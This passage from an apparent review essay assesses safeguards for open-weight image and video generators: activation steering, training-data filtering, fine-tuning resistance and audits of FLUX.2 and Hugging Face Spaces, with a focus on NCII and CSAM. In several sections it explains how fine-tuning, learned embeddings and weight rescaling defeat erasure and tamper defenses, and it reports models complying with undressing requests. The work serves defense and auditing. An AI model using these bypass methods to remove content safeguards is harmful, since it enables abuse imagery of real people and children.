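In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) steered each of nine open-weight video models with a single fixed direction in its activations. To find the direction, they generated sample videos, had a classifier label each one safe or unsafe, and looked for the direction that best tracked the labels. Their method, REINS, adds this direction at a layer about halfway through the network during the first half of the denoising steps. It then rescales each channel to its original size, because the addition alone can distort colors.

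REINS raised the share of safe videos for every model on two benchmarks. The average rose from 0.51 to 0.74 on one and from 0.25 to 0.46 on the other. The largest gain was for a version of LTX-Video that animates a still picture, from 0.06 to 0.58, though about four in ten of its videos were still unsafe. The smallest gain was 0.06.

Kundu and colleagues say that the method preserves quality, which is roughly right for movement. But on visual quality, an automated judge preferred the steered videos only 39 percent of the time on the first benchmark and 47 percent on the second, where 50 percent would be a tie. The results also depend heavily on which layer is steered. Steering near the end of the network gave a perfect safety rate because the videos were no longer coherent.

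They also tried the same recipe on the noisy latent instead of the activations, using one small model:

| Method | Safe share, ordinary prompts | Safe share, adversarial prompts | Visual quality preferred, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.52 | 0.42 | 50% (the reference) |
| Noise-space steering | 0.49 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| Prompt filter | 0.67 | 0.61 | 38.5% |
| REINS | 0.72 | 0.79 | 51.5% |

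Weak steering of the latent changed nothing, and strong steering produced frames of a single color. Kundu and colleagues conclude from this that safety is a property of the activations and not of the latent. The result supports only the narrower claim that steering the latent in one fixed direction does not work for this model. FlowGuard and InGuard find plenty of evidence about safety in latents with trained classifiers, and Steering Fields, the method by Facchiano and colleagues, avoids the problem by computing a new direction at every step.

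The prompt filter improved the safe share by 0.15 on ordinary prompts and by 0.19 on adversarial ones, so the claim that it collapses under attack is also too strong. REINS still did clearly better, especially on the adversarial prompts, for which it had not been tuned.

### Borrowing a direction from another model

Finding a safety direction normally requires unsafe examples for each generator, which many developers would rather not collect. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) instead computed the direction in a language model, using 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They then ran 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and the image generator's text encoder, and fitted a mapping between the two sets of activations. Although fitted only on harmless texts, the mapping converts the safety direction into one that steers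 the text encoder's output.

A direction borrowed from the language model Llama 3.1 worked about as well as one learned on the image generator itself. Without either, 30.4 percent of Z-Image-Turbo's pictures from a set of inappropriate prompts were unsafe. The direction learned on the generator lowered this to 9.1 percent and the borrowed one to 10.5 percent, with nearly identical picture quality. A different way of fitting the mapping between the two models lowered it to 0.2 percent, but the pictures were much further from real ones by a standard measure. Borrowed directions also reduced unsafe output from a video model, Wan2.2.

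On FLUX.1-schnell, a random direction hardly lowered the unsafe rate, from 30.7 to 28.1 percent. The direction borrowed from Llama lowered it to 11.4 percent or less, so that drop must come from the direction's content. On Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction cut the rate to 17.1 percent, so some of the improvement on that model comes from any disturbance to the text encoder.

### Is there one unsafe direction?

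REINS and the borrowed directions both rely on the assumption that unsafe content has enough in common for one direction to deal with it. Poppi and colleagues also tried one direction per category, which worked better when they knew which category a prompt belonged to. Park, Lee and Shim challenged the single-direction assumption in *Keep It CALM* (October 2026) by examining how text encoders represent unsafe terms.

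As a harmless example, suppose a shop wants no bad weather in its catalog pictures. Removing the direction for rain leaves snow and fog. Removing enough directions to cover all three may also change swimming pools and white tablecloths. Park and colleagues call this the coverage-selectivity trade-off. Coverage is how much of the unwanted material the removed directions account for, and selectivity is how little their removal disturbs everything else.

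They took 30 terms from each of seven unsafe categories and measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a set of vectors spreads over and would be 1 if they all lay along one line. Individual categories had an effective rank of about 22, and the pooled set had 187.47. Since 210 terms can span at most 210 directions, almost every term added a direction of its own. Directions fitted to six categories covered the seventh much less well than those six, and adding more directions did not close the gap.

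In a test of selectivity, a linear classifier trained to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones caught 94.5 percent of unsafe terms it had not seen. But it also flagged 27.0 percent of harmless terms from related subjects, such as combat sports, historical conflict and medical emergencies, compared with 3.4 percent of general harmless terms. Removing the unsafe directions disturbed these related terms more than the general ones, and the damage grew with the number of directions removed.

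These findings conflict with REINS less than they seem to. A linear classifier scores terms along a single direction, so its 94.5 percent shows that one direction can be enough to recognize most unsafe terms, although the high effective rank shows that removing their meaning takes more than one. A varied list of harmless words would probably have a high effective rank too, and Park and colleagues found that unsafe categories overlap about as little as unrelated harmless ones do. REINS also acts deep inside a video model, where the request has already combined with the emerging scene, and the geometry may be simpler there. The 27.0 percent is a more serious problem for single-direction methods, because a video service has to handle boxing matches and hospital dramas, and the main REINS results do not measure the effect on them.

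### Correcting only what needs it

CALM, short for Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation, is their alternative. It stores matched pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases and checks whether the prompt is closer to the unsafe or the harmless member of each pair. If no category leans toward the unsafe side, the prompt goes through unchanged. Otherwise, CALM corrects only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary, and moves each one no further than necessary. With a single category, the correction is

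$$h^* = h - (q\cdot h + m)\,q \quad\text{if } q\cdot h + m > 0$$

The direction $q$ has length 1 and points from the harmless phrases toward the unsafe ones, and $m$ is a safety margin. In the earlier street example, each token has one number for wetness and one for how crisp the buildings look. If the matched phrases differ only in wetness, then $q = (1, 0)$. With a margin of 0.5, a token at $(2, 5)$ moves to $(-0.5, 5)$, which makes the street dry and leaves the buildings unchanged. A token at $(-1, 5)$ is already dry enough, so it does not move.

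CALM applies the same idea to guidance during denoising and subtracts only the part that points toward the unsafe side. Among text edits of equal size, those using matched pairs preserved harmless terms better than those removing unsafe directions, and choosing the category for each prompt preserved them better still. Park and colleagues also report fewer unsafe pictures from several newer generators, including FLUX.1.

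CALM's selectivity limits it to what its list of pairs covers. It also uses the encoded prompt to determine whether to act, so unwanted content that enters through an uploaded photograph or an inverted latent might never trigger it.

### On a server and on a private computer

Most of these methods assume that the defender runs the model. *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for a related method, which shifts prompt embeddings during generation when the text and latent together look unsafe. It assumes the attacker can send any prompt but has no other access, while the defender has full access to the model. This fits a hosted service well, because the operator can stop a run early, return a safe picture instead of a refusal, and log alarms for account monitoring, and the user cannot switch any of these measures off.

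Users who control the code can leave out detectors and steering code as easily as the filters that ship with open weights. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that steering does not remove a model's ability to produce unsafe content. A method that uses internal access to move a model toward safe output could also be used to move it toward unsafe output.

Unlike detection, steering could be built into a model's weights before release, so that everyone who downloaded the model would get its effect. A developer could do this with a fixed direction, such as the one that Poppi and colleagues add to the text encoder's output. The steering in CAT and CALM depends on the prompt, so building it into the weights would require extra network layers or further training. Fine-tuning could still undo a direction stored in the weights, and the experiments on these steering methods do not measure how much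 training that would take.

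## Experiments on filtering training data and resisting modification

Learned embeddings brought erased objects back because the models had kept most of their ability to draw them after erasure. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent that ability from forming. If a developer removes every picture of a teapot before training, the model should not learn to draw teapots, so there should be no such ability to recover.

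### Never learned, or learned and suppressed

If a model drew teapots using thousands of weights that encode spouts, handles and glaze, and one number that connects them to the word "teapot", erasure could set that number to zero and leave the weights in place. Later fine-tuning would then have very little to repair, whereas a model trained without teapots would have to learn everything from new pictures. Real networks are less tidy, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on language models with a similar result. Fine-tuning rarely changed the models' underlying abilities. It mostly added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning restored abilities that the wrapper had hidden.

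This case for filtering is weaker for image generators because they combine concepts. A model that has seen white teapots and blue cups can usually draw a blue teapot. Removing only the blue teapots from its training set achieves little, so the developer has to remove all teapots or everything blue. Even with all teapots removed, the model may have learned about spouts from watering cans.

Creţu and colleagues point out that CSAM combines concepts in the same way. A model that has learned about children and adult sexual content might combine them without having seen any CSAM, so removing known CSAM is not enough. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow this recommendation, but nobody had tested whether this filtering works.

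### Filtering pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 automated detectors of children in pictures, which used the picture, its caption or both. The best found 93.9 percent of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35.0 percent of those that did not. About 7 percent of the pictures in the dataset showed a child. If the share were the same in a training set of two billion pictures, the detector would miss about 8.5 million pictures of children.

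On a second dataset, another combination of detectors found 92.4 percent with fewer false alarms, but labeling all 34 million pictures with it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. The team used the first detector on both datasets and removed about 27 percent of each.

For each dataset, they then trained one model on all the images and one on the filtered set. Both models started from the same weights and saw their images in the same order, so differences between them should come from the filter. They trained the denoiser from scratch but used a pretrained text encoder and autoencoder, as is common.

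Testing such models on real abuse material would be illegal and unethical, so the team used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, which also combines two concepts. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

Filtering made the target only slightly harder to produce. In the security game, a user needed at most 12 tries for a 95 percent chance of success, meaning that roughly 22 to 24 percent of pictures succeeded. Raters also thought the children in the filtered models' pictures looked seven to eight years older than those in the unfiltered model's. Further training removed most of both effects, bringing the number of tries to within one of the unfiltered model's and the age difference down to about three years. Filtering had no significant effect on how well a model could learn a particular person's likeness.

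A better detector would help with a hosted model. The team also tested what would happen if training data were filtered perfectly, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a cartoon character that first appeared after the model's training. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses, so the model had combined the new concept with one from its original training.

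The filter also affected ordinary uses. On one dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures included children. Mothers looked older on both datasets. On one of them, the filtered model's pictures of women and mothers were also more often stylized, for example as paintings. These changes mostly did not show up in standard quality scores. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed two of the problems but caused new ones.

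Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight models. The claim about open-weight models holds for users who are willing to train the model further. Someone who only types prompts into a downloaded filtered model faces the same modest obstacle as a user of a hosted service. Nobody can check how closely glasses stand in for the real target. The models were also small by commercial standards, and the team expects larger training sets to make filtering less effective because more unwanted pictures would get through. Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers filtered out sexual pictures, could still produce some explicit ones.

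### A language model with gaps in its knowledge

Filtering looks much more effective in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text about biology that could also help someone cause harm. They screened every document against a list of keywords, and in one version a classifier rechecked those that contained at least two. The stricter version removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training set. The models' scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

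The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, which covered about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) and took around 17 hours on two data-center graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what defenses added after training could withstand. Those defenses included circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when an unwanted topic comes up.

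Ordinary fine-tuning also matters because people adapt open-weight models for many harmless purposes. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge.

Seventeen hours is still far short of the 20 years that Creţu and colleagues suggest as a goal. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the training material to be harder to get, because their benchmark and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

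### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that what a model contains and how fast it can learn are separate properties. Their simplest example is a model that takes an input $X$, either 1 or −1, and outputs $aX$, where the right answer is $X$. With $a = 0$, the output is 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. But the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, whose slope at $a=0$ is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and makes the model perfect. It learns this fast because the input already contains the answer.

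Two versions of the same model can also learn at different speeds. Suppose the output is $y = ab$ and training should move it toward a target $y^*$. One small step changes the output by about

$$\Delta y \approx -\eta\,(a^2+b^2)\,(y-y^*)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give an output of 1. But $a^2+b^2$ is 2 for one pair and 100.01 for the other, so the second version moves about 50 times as far in one step. Attention layers have the same freedom, because making the queries larger and the keys smaller by the same factor leaves their product unchanged.

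Rosati and colleagues rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way and fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on questions about the missing subject:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

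On the training questions, rescaling eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage. It also made the unfiltered model, which had learned everything the filter would have removed, look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the original results are "simply artifacts" of how the model's weights were represented.

The table supports a weaker claim. New questions test recovered knowledge better, and on those rescaling closed about 60 percent of the gap. The remaining 6 points may be due to chance, since each version was run only three times. The comparison also speeds up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, while a real attacker could speed up either. And 293 steps is far fewer than 10,000. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to these runs and say that filtering can still be useful. Still, they make a sound theoretical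 point that the absence of information from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it.

### What carries over to image models

The theoretical argument applies to any network trained by gradient descent, including a denoiser. The success of *Deep Ignorance* is harder to transfer to image models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. A visual concept seems to fall in between. Drawing a teapot takes specific knowledge, but a model can also learn much of it from pictures of jugs and kettles.

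Training material is also much easier to find for images. Expert biology texts may be expensive to assemble, but textual inversion learned an object's appearance from three to five pictures, and ordinary photographs are widely available.

Pictures are also harder to filter than text. A technical subject has its own vocabulary, so keywords can help identify documents about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, more than 90 percent of the documents passed the keyword screen without further review. Captions, however, often leave out what a picture shows. In the first dataset that Creţu and colleagues tested, the best detector that used only captions found 58.8 percent of the children.

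The filtered language models could still answer questions about the missing subject when given a passage containing the answer. This weakness matters for image editing because an uploaded photograph similarly supplies what the image model's weights lack. Circuit breaking helped the language models resist such passages, but no defense in the study withstood a passage combined with fine-tuning.

Results vary even among language models. Casper and colleagues mention an ineffective attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They suggest that a filter's details matter a lot, and that developers publish too few of them for outsiders to compare filters.

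### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer can also try to make a finished model difficult to retrain, which researchers call immunization. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) immunized Stable Diffusion 1.5 by minimizing

$$-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2 + \beta\sum_j \|h_j-\xi_j\|^2$$

on pictures of the unwanted concept. The term with the minus sign is the usual training error, so the model gets worse at predicting noise for the concept. The other term pushes the activations $h_j$ in each layer toward random noise $\xi_j$ with the same average and spread, and $\beta$ sets how much this counts. Without it, a model could draw bad teapots while its inner layers still held most of what it knew about good ones.

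GIFT alternates these immunization steps with ordinary training on harmless pictures, rather than adding the two goals together. Each immunization step therefore starts from weights that were just trained on harmless pictures, which helps keep it from undoing that training.

The main test for art styles was Van Gogh. After erasure with ESD, fine-tuning brought the style back by step 100. GIFT blocked its return until about step 600. After that, the model began to copy the pictures used for fine-tuning, and a prompt for a cat in Van Gogh's style produced a near copy of one of them. Abdalla and colleagues count this as a success because the model could not apply the style to new subjects, though an artist worried about copies of existing paintings might disagree.

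A block of 600 steps is also short, taking between two and fifteen minutes at the speeds Creţu and colleagues report for similar models.

GIFT's main advantage is that it does less harm to the model's other abilities. An earlier immunization method, IMMA, completely stopped the style from returning in the same test, but it made the model much worse at learning and drawing harmless subjects. In tests on 26 everyday objects, models treated with GIFT learned harmless subjects, such as a bass guitar, about as well as the untreated model. However, GIFT protects against one concept at a time and needs representative pictures of it. Abdalla and colleagues also warn that quality may suffer for harmless concepts that look like the unwanted one.

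### Slowing down all further training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to slow down training itself. Their method, SpecDef, relies on the fact that a steep error surface forces training to take small steps. Suppose the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(10{,}000\,\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$$

and training should bring both weights to zero. Each step multiplies $\theta_1$ by $1-10{,}000\,\eta$ and $\theta_2$ by $1-\eta$. If the learning rate $\eta$ is above 0.0002, $\theta_1$ grows without limit. At a safe rate of 0.0001, $\theta_2$ shrinks by only 0.01 percent per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Without the steep direction, a rate of 1 would bring $\theta_2$ to zero in one step.

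SpecDef deliberately creates steep directions. It greatly increases how far the weight matrices in a few layers stretch certain inputs, then adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's output stays the same, but fine-tuning either makes hardly any progress or ruins the model.

This worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. On language models, a strong enough setting made training collapse at every learning rate tested, while benchmark scores before training changed by at most about one point. The team also tried to bring Van Gogh's style back to an erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using adapters. These are their results beside those from *GIFT*, where an epoch is one pass through the training pictures:

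| Defense | Test by Abdalla and colleagues | Test by Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Style back by step 100 | Style back within 10 epochs |
| IMMA | Only noise | Style back within 10 epochs |
| GIFT | Blocked until about step 600, then copies | – |
| SpecDef | – | Still blocked after 50 epochs |

IMMA looks very strong in one test and weak in the other. According to Abdalla and colleagues, IMMA prepares a model for one kind of fine-tuning, so it may not stop other kinds. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning therefore means little unless the kind of fine-tuning is stated.

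Rosati and colleagues found something similar when they retested ten earlier defenses for language models. At the highest learning rate, nine failed after 20 to 66 training steps, and the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model failed after 126, far fewer than 10,000. At a lower rate, the filtered model resisted for all 510 steps of the test. Filtering outperformed the other defenses at both rates, although it was tested on a different base model.

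SpecDef blocks training of every kind, so a shop could not teach the model its own products, and a hobbyist could not add a new painting style. It can also make the model much larger. Applying it to every layer of a small language model increased the number of parameters from 360 million to 876 million.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of such defenses, including their own, using resources that grow in proportion to the size of the model. In the most demanding case they tried with the small language model, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They recommend the approach for preventing accidents, such as a company removing a safeguard while fine-tuning for something else, but rule it out as security against a determined attacker.

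### Fine-tuning resistance and internal edits

A model that has never learned to draw teapots should be slow to learn them in fine-tuning, and there should be little knowledge of them for steering to bring out. But slow fine-tuning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because with SpecDef a model keeps everything it knew and still resists training.

SpecDef should do nothing against edits to latents or embeddings, because the denoiser's altered weights give the same output as the original ones for every input. An inverted latent therefore leads to the same picture, and even textual inversion, which involves a search, should run at its usual speed. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues say that their work does not address attacks made while a model is running.

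GIFT might do better, because it disturbs the activations that an internal edit would use. Abdalla and colleagues tested it only against fine-tuning and adapters, though they say IMMA had earlier succeeded against textual inversion.

*Deep Ignorance* provides the most direct evidence. Keeping the weights fixed, O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to a language model's activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to new questions. Filtering held up well when the model judged each possible answer separately, but the changes were surprisingly effective when it saw all the choices at once. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes relied on general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than on hidden knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant.

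None of these image experiments includes a comparable test. Creţu and colleagues varied the prompts and the training, but did not try learned embeddings, inverted photographs or steering on their filtered models. Casper and colleagues list changes to latents among the kinds of tampering that researchers have not yet studied properly alongside tamper-resistant training.

It would be most useful to test learned embeddings first. If no embedding could make a filtered model produce teapots from fresh noise, that would be good evidence that the model had never learned them. Tests with inverted latents would give weaker evidence, because those latents already contain much of the original picture.

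## Audits of released models and hosting sites

Many experiments on erasure and filtering used older models, or small ones trained for the purpose. Audits instead test the models and websites that people use. Most auditors work only with prompts and uploaded photographs, so they learn much more about what a product does for an ordinary user than about what it could do after someone modifies it.

### A test that the developer commissioned

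Before releasing FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test whether the family's five open-weight models would produce NCII or CSAM. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, and Cinder ran the same evaluation on leading open-weight models from other companies. People judged the results, and for NCII they considered whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded picture or general knowledge. They also noted how a model avoided a violation, for example by ignoring the prompt or cropping the picture, and Black Forest Labs used these notes to refine its fine-tuning.

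Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance developed or funded. The small klein models had the fewest. Fine-tuning cut violations by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the FLUX.2 models.

These figures are all relative to the worst model tested, Hunyuan Image 3.0, and the company gives no absolute rates. A model with a tenth of the worst model's failure rate would fail on 6 percent of prompts if the worst failed on 60 percent, but on only 0.5 percent if the worst failed on 5 percent. A user who wants a 95 percent chance of success would need 49 tries in the first case and 598 in the second, by the formula from the teapot game. At 10 seconds per picture, that is about 8 minutes or 1 hour and 40 minutes. A real user might need less time because they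 can reuse a prompt that works.

The comparison is also uneven. Models that accept both text and photographs faced both kinds of attack, while the others faced only one, so this difference could account for part of the gap. Black Forest Labs does not specify whether every model received all 3,800 prompts. It also paid for the test and decided what to publish, and a company with worse results would have had less reason to publish. These problems probably do not fully explain a tenfold gap, but I would not rely much on the exact factor. The results cover FLUX.2, not FLUX 3 Image Klein, which came out eight months later.

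The company wanted the comparison partly to judge marginal risk, meaning how much harm a new model adds when others are already available. A low violation rate is good evidence of low marginal risk, but all violations count equally toward the rate. A model with a lower rate but more convincing pictures could still add to the harm.

Further tests with Cinder suggested that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining violations. That depends on whether the people who deploy these models use it.

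### How many demos have filters

Hugging Face is the largest site for sharing open-weight models. It also hosts Spaces, small web applications that let visitors try a model in the browser. The site had 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. Anyone can download the model behind a typical Space, but visitors to the Space use a hosted service and cannot remove its filters.

Most Spaces seem to have no filters to remove. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the non-governmental organization AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3 percent showed signs of checking the output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. According to a later letter from the US Congress, the study reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, so about 15 showed signs of an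 output check. These typically relied on the safety classifier that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

The review covered only code that the Spaces' own creators had written. It would not detect safeguards in the weights, and it could miss filtering by another company's service that a Space sends requests to. Bouchaud and Semenzin also warn that their automated review could have misclassified some Spaces. Still, these errors would have to be very common to change the overall result.

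Bouchaud and Semenzin tested whether the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces had safeguards of their own. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and asked each model, in plain words, to undress the person. Seven complied. Nine models and one request are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site. The team did not try rewording or disguising the request, which might have made the other two models comply.

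### What people asked a decoy to do

Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up image-editing Spaces of their own that never produced a picture. Visitors could upload a photograph and type a request, but they always got an error message. In one week, the Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted them, and the team checked a subset by hand. The numbers in the right-hand column follow from the published percentages:

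| Submissions | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualize the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Of these, showing a woman | 95% | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

A follow-up, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), puts the share involving children at up to 4.5 percent but does not specify whether this is a share of all submissions. If it is, it roughly agrees with the original figures, which work out at 4.9 percent of all submissions.

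Only 3.6 percent of requests involved a recognizable person such as a celebrity. The others shown appeared to be private individuals, although the team could not tell how many were real rather than AI-generated.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 percent a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. That argument is reasonable for Spaces that do, but the share could be lower on popular general-purpose editors. People with ordinary tasks may prefer a well-known tool, while an unknown one may attract people whose requests failed elsewhere. Removing duplicates could also have raised the share. If the team matched submissions by text alone, a hundred identical requests to remove a background would count once, while sexual requests with varied wording would each count.

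To protect visitors' privacy, the team recorded no accounts or IP addresses, so nobody can tell how many people made the 789 sexual requests. If one person kept rewording a failed request, each version would be counted. The experiment is strong evidence that many requests to such tools are abusive, but it is weak evidence of how many users make abusive requests.

These visitors could only type a request and upload a picture, so the experiment cannot measure how often people use internal edits. But since seven of nine leading models complied with a plain request, most people with such aims have little reason to learn about latents or activations.

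### Hugging Face's response

AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings before publishing them on July 28, 2026. Two days later, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online. The Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

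Also on July 30, Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked how the company had reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had since found capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked how a person could report a tool that someone had used against them, and how Hugging Face divides responsibility with the people who build Spaces and the developers of the underlying models. She set a deadline of August 20. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply.

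Hugging Face's position is known mainly from its comments to *WIRED*, which Hassan's letter summarizes. The company acknowledged a gap in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had tried either measure and what had prevented it.

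In August, Bouchaud and Faddoul responded to a related objection, that nobody can moderate Spaces because they run whatever code their creators write. They built a program that tests Spaces from outside. According to Hugging Face's own data, 83 percent of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a framework that allows other programs to send them requests.

A detector of nudity alone would also flag lawful adult content, so Bouchaud and Faddoul argue that a test for NCII must check whether the person in the uploaded picture is still recognizable in the result. If $y$ is the test photograph and $x$ the picture that comes back, a Space fails when

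$$\mathrm{sim}(f(y), f(x)) > \tau_1 \quad\text{and}\quad s(x) > \tau_2$$

Here $f$ turns a face into a vector, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors match, and $s$ scores sexual content. The thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set how strict the test is. If $\tau_1$ is too high, the test misses pictures in which editing has slightly changed the face, and if it is too low, a picture of someone else may count as a match.

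The program found several Spaces that could undress the person in a photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates, and they acknowledge that the method can miss sexualized pictures without nudity. It also misses pictures of celebrities made without an uploaded photograph. Because the method compares only a Space's inputs and outputs, it should work equally well on a Space whose author uses adapters or activation steering.

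This weakens the case for doing nothing, but it does not refute Hugging Face's statement about scanning everything on the platform. Testing a Space occasionally is a much smaller job than checking every picture it makes. The company could test popular image editors automatically and require filters on those that fail.

### What video developers disclose

Hugging Face did not train most of the models it hosts, and their developers often publish little about safeguards. The ten video model families that Kamachee and colleagues reviewed each had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in a month. Besides data filtering and fine-tuning, the team checked for tests, staged releases and licence terms:

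| Disclosure | Model families, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 2, one of them only by email |
| Safety fine-tuning or concept erasure | 0 |
| Testing whether the model produces sexual content | 2, one of them only by email |
| Testing after harmful fine-tuning | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Licence terms that forbid NCII | 5 |

The most common safeguard is a licence term, which does not change the model itself. Kamachee and colleagues found no disclosure of any kind for the LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1 families. Only the report on NVIDIA's Cosmos models described testing for sexual content and CSAM. The developers of CogVideoX were the only ones to reply to the researchers' questions. They said they had filtered data and run tests but did not explain how.

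Kamachee and colleagues searched only for reports in English, so they may have missed disclosures by developers who work mainly in other languages. But a company choosing a video model for its product cannot tell from the documents they found what the model will refuse to generate. For example, the report on Wan 2.1 mentions in one sentence that all the training data was scored and filtered for sexual content, but gives no threshold or error rate. Its developer, Alibaba, did not reply when asked for details.

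Black Forest Labs disclosed a lot by comparison. It published a test of the models that people download and described what its labelers looked for. But like the ten video developers, it reported no results after fine-tuning.

### Why auditors ask for full access

A test that varies only the prompt and any uploaded picture imitates misuse of a hosted model fairly well, because users can rarely change anything else. But Kamachee and colleagues point out that it does not account for the simple modifications people can make to an open-weight model.

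Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods. The methods performed similarly with ordinary prompts and differed widely only with learned embeddings, so an auditor limited to sending prompts would have had little basis for telling the best from the worst.

For FLUX.2, a 77 percent reduction means that the earlier version had more than four times as many violations, and a 98 percent reduction means 50 times as many. So the models could still make some of these pictures after the company filtered the training data, and later fine-tuning lowered the rate. Here too, the figures don't show whether fine-tuning removed the ability or only disconnected it from the words and photographs in the test. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to take more skill, data and computing to get around than those of other models. That is plausible, but Cinder's tests did not measure it.

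With the weights, an auditor can fine-tune the model and record how quickly violations return. The auditor can also search for embeddings that bring back a removed concept, or can steer the activations toward it. Anyone can run these tests once the weights are public, but an audit before release gives the developer time to fix a problem or keep the weights private.

Auditors also need material that a developer may never release, such as earlier versions of the model and records of how it filtered the training data. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of FLUX.2, which outsiders cannot do. Someone with the same access and permission to modify the models could measure how much fine-tuning makes the final version fail as often as the early one. This direct test of how long the company's own safeguards last would be more useful to a regulator than a comparison with a rival's model.

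Because the source code of Hugging Face Spaces was public, Bouchaud and Semenzin could examine more than inputs and outputs, which let them check hundreds of Spaces for filters. They tested only nine models by hand.

### Testing within the law

In many countries, making CSAM is a crime even if the image is AI-generated, and a tester's good intentions may not be a defense. Testing whether a model can generate CSAM could therefore produce an illegal image, which is why the UK has moved to let authorized organizations carry out such tests. Kamachee and colleagues cite legal and ethical barriers and social taboos as reasons for the shortage of open research on sexual video generation.

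Testing for NCII is easier to do safely because an auditor can use a picture of an adult who does not exist, and a decoy does not have to generate anything. For CSAM, Creţu and colleagues used a harmless combination of concepts instead. Black Forest Labs reports that labelers judged possible CSAM by the person's apparent age and by nudity or other sexual features, but it does not explain the legal arrangements that allowed this. Without that information, another developer would find it hard to repeat the test lawfully.

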